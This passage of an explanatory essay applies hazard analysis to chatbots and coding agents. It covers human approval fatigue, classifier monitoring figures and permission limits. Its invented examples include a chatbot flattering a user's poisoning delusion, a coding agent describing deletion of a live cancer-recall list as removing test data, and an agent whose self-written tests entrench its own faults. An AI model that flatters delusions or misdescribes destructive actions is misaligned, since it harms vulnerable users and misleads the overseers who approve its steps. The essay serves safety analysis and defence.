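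The second group understood the assistant better but submitted letters with more errors. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. In interviews, most participants in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

The evidence is tentative. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the groups did not differ clearly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group and 22 per cent of those accepted by the other. The longer video was also more than twice the length of the shorter one, which may have tired people. Still, a developer should not count an explanation as a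 risk control without testing it, since a user can know that a chatbot produces likely continuations of a text without knowing that it may invent a reference.

Because a chatbot may change what users believe about themselves or the world, flattery, emotional attachment and delusional beliefs are harder to analyse than planted spelling errors, which are easy to recognise. In an invented example, a man suspects that his neighbours are poisoning his water. He tells a chatbot that the water tastes of metal, and it calls his concern reasonable and names poisons with a metallic taste. He returns each day with new observations, and the chatbot always agrees. He stops drinking tap water and prepares to confront the neighbours.

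In STPA terms, the hazard is that a person in a mental health crisis is about to act on a delusion and nobody who could help knows about it. He mistakenly believes that the chatbot independently confirms his suspicion. This matches Harrington's prompt about two sources that rest on the same data, since the chatbot's only information about his situation comes from him. The chatbot's flattery makes the confirmation more convincing. His attachment to it can remove other feedback, for instance if he now talks to the chatbot instead of his sister, who would have disagreed.

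If a user has a delusion that his water is contaminated, a notice that chatbots make mistakes would rely on the judgement that his illness has impaired. The developer could instead write a hundred long conversations in which a user describes a delusion, and set a limit on how often the model may affirm it, at the start and after thirty messages. The test also needs cases in which the water really is contaminated, since a chatbot that dismisses every worry would cause harm too.

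Ordinary user tests would probably miss this hazard. If one user in 1,000 is vulnerable in this way, a test with 15 people has a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. A chatbot with ten million users would have 10,000 such users.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

An agent can cause harm directly, for instance by deleting a file, so developers often make it ask the user first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In auto mode, a program called a classifier makes most of these decisions instead, by sorting commands into acceptable and dangerous ones.

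People who approve 97 per cent of an agent's requests aren't necessarily careless, because if 99 per cent of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. To measure how well people oversee an agent, researchers have to include commands they know to be dangerous, as in a usability test with deliberately planted errors.

Anthropic tested how well people and a classifier block an agent's dangerous commands, according to the technology blog Hyrax. People blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems to explain only part of the problem, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the commands would do, or assumed that the agent would not propose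 anything dangerous.

These figures come from a company that was justifying a change to its own product, and testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. The comparison also needs the share of safe commands blocked, since a classifier that blocked every command would stop 100 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. The inference is plausible, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another solution rather than because they have found a danger.

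Experienced users often stop approving individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. The longest sessions lasted more than 40 minutes. These users now monitor the agent instead of approving its steps, and Bainbridge thought people could sustain monitoring for only about half an hour when little happens. More interruptions may mean they direct their attention better, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they missed.

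### Two hundred requests in a day

In an invented example, a programmer at the breast-screening service asks a coding agent to tidy up the software that sends recall letters. The agent makes 200 requests that day, mostly to read files and run tests. Late in the afternoon, it asks to delete a list and describes this as removing old test data. The list is in fact the live record of women who are waiting for a recall letter. The programmer approves. An STPA analyst might record the case like this:

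| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A woman's cancer grows untreated |
| Hazard | The service has no record of the women it must recall |
| Unsafe control action | The programmer approves a delete command while the command applies to the live recall list |
| False belief about the state of the system | The agent is working on a test copy |
| False belief about the agent's behaviour | Its requests are harmless |
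| Missing feedback | The request does not show which database the agent is connected to |

The second belief grows stronger with each harmless request. By Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, the estimated chance that the next request is harmful is 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. The estimate is 10 per cent after 8 harmless requests and 0.5 per cent after 198, so the programmer has good reason to think a typical request is safe.

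But a request to delete something is not typical. If only three of the earlier requests were to delete anything, the same rule gives 1/5, forty times as high. Her mistake is to judge a rare and dangerous kind of request by her experience with common, harmless ones.

Nothing during the day corrects this mistake. When a request is harmless, the result is the same whether or not she reads it, so she learns that reading makes no difference. Reading every request would also take her 50 minutes a day, at 15 seconds each, and if she were told to read everything carefully, she would probably stop doing so on the first busy afternoon.

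The analyst can write constraints that work even if she reads nothing:

- The agent's account must not have permission to delete or change live records.
- The database must keep deleted records for 30 days in a place the agent cannot reach.

An inspector can test the first constraint by running a delete command from the agent's account and checking that it fails. The second limits the damage if someone has set the permissions wrongly.

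A classifier would reduce this hazard less than the permission limit would, though it covers more kinds of danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. With 200 requests a day, the programmer would receive about 50 dangerous ones in 250 working days. If she blocked 5 per cent of them, 47 or 48 would get through, compared with five or six if a classifier blocked 89 per cent. The permission limit would prevent every deletion of the live list, but the agent could still write code that sends letters to the wrong address, so the service still needs to test the code.

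Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. When the programmer needs the agent to repair a live record, she will ask for an exception to the limit. Carlucci and colleagues warn that such exceptions can accumulate over months, although each one looks reasonable. A further constraint could make every exception expire when the task ends.

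After an accident, the programmer might start rejecting useful requests, such as an urgent security update. Carlucci and colleagues list this overcorrection among their scenarios. Permission limits also help here, because they let her approve routine requests without risking the recall list.

### What carries over from devices and vehicles

The basic reasoning of hazard analysis applies to agents with little change. Users still tend to check less after a long run of good results. Preferring design changes to warnings matters even more when one person receives hundreds of requests a day.

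Test results are less likely to hold in later use for chatbots and agents than for medical devices. A hospital may use the same version of a device for years, but an AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitoring then remains tuned to the old model. Earlier tests of the human reviewer also become out of date. A chatbot developer can't recruit test participants from every group of users, as a device manufacturer can with its intended users, because the developer doesn't know all the groups.

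Independent checks are also harder to preserve. A mammogram exists whether or not the screening tool marks it, but a coding agent may write the program as well as the explanation and tests that the reviewer uses to judge it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the agent's code and tests can gradually become the standard for its later work, so that a systematic fault becomes part of the check that should find it. The company therefore needs some tests that the agent can't write or change.

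An analyst who can't list an agent's uses can instead list the actions it could take, such as deleting records, sending messages or making payments. People have to give the agent access before it can take these actions, so they can also limit that access. Listing actions works only if the access is narrow, because an agent that can run any command on a computer with full permissions has almost as many possible actions as a chatbot has topics.

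A chatbot that only produces text can still cause harm through what its readers believe, and no permission setting prevents that, so Khlaaf's approach is more useful for chatbots. A developer can't assess every conversation, but it can define envelopes for the uses in which a false belief is most dangerous, such as questions about medicines or conversations with people in crisis, and test those separately. After release, it would have to look for the remaining dangerous uses and assess each one it finds.
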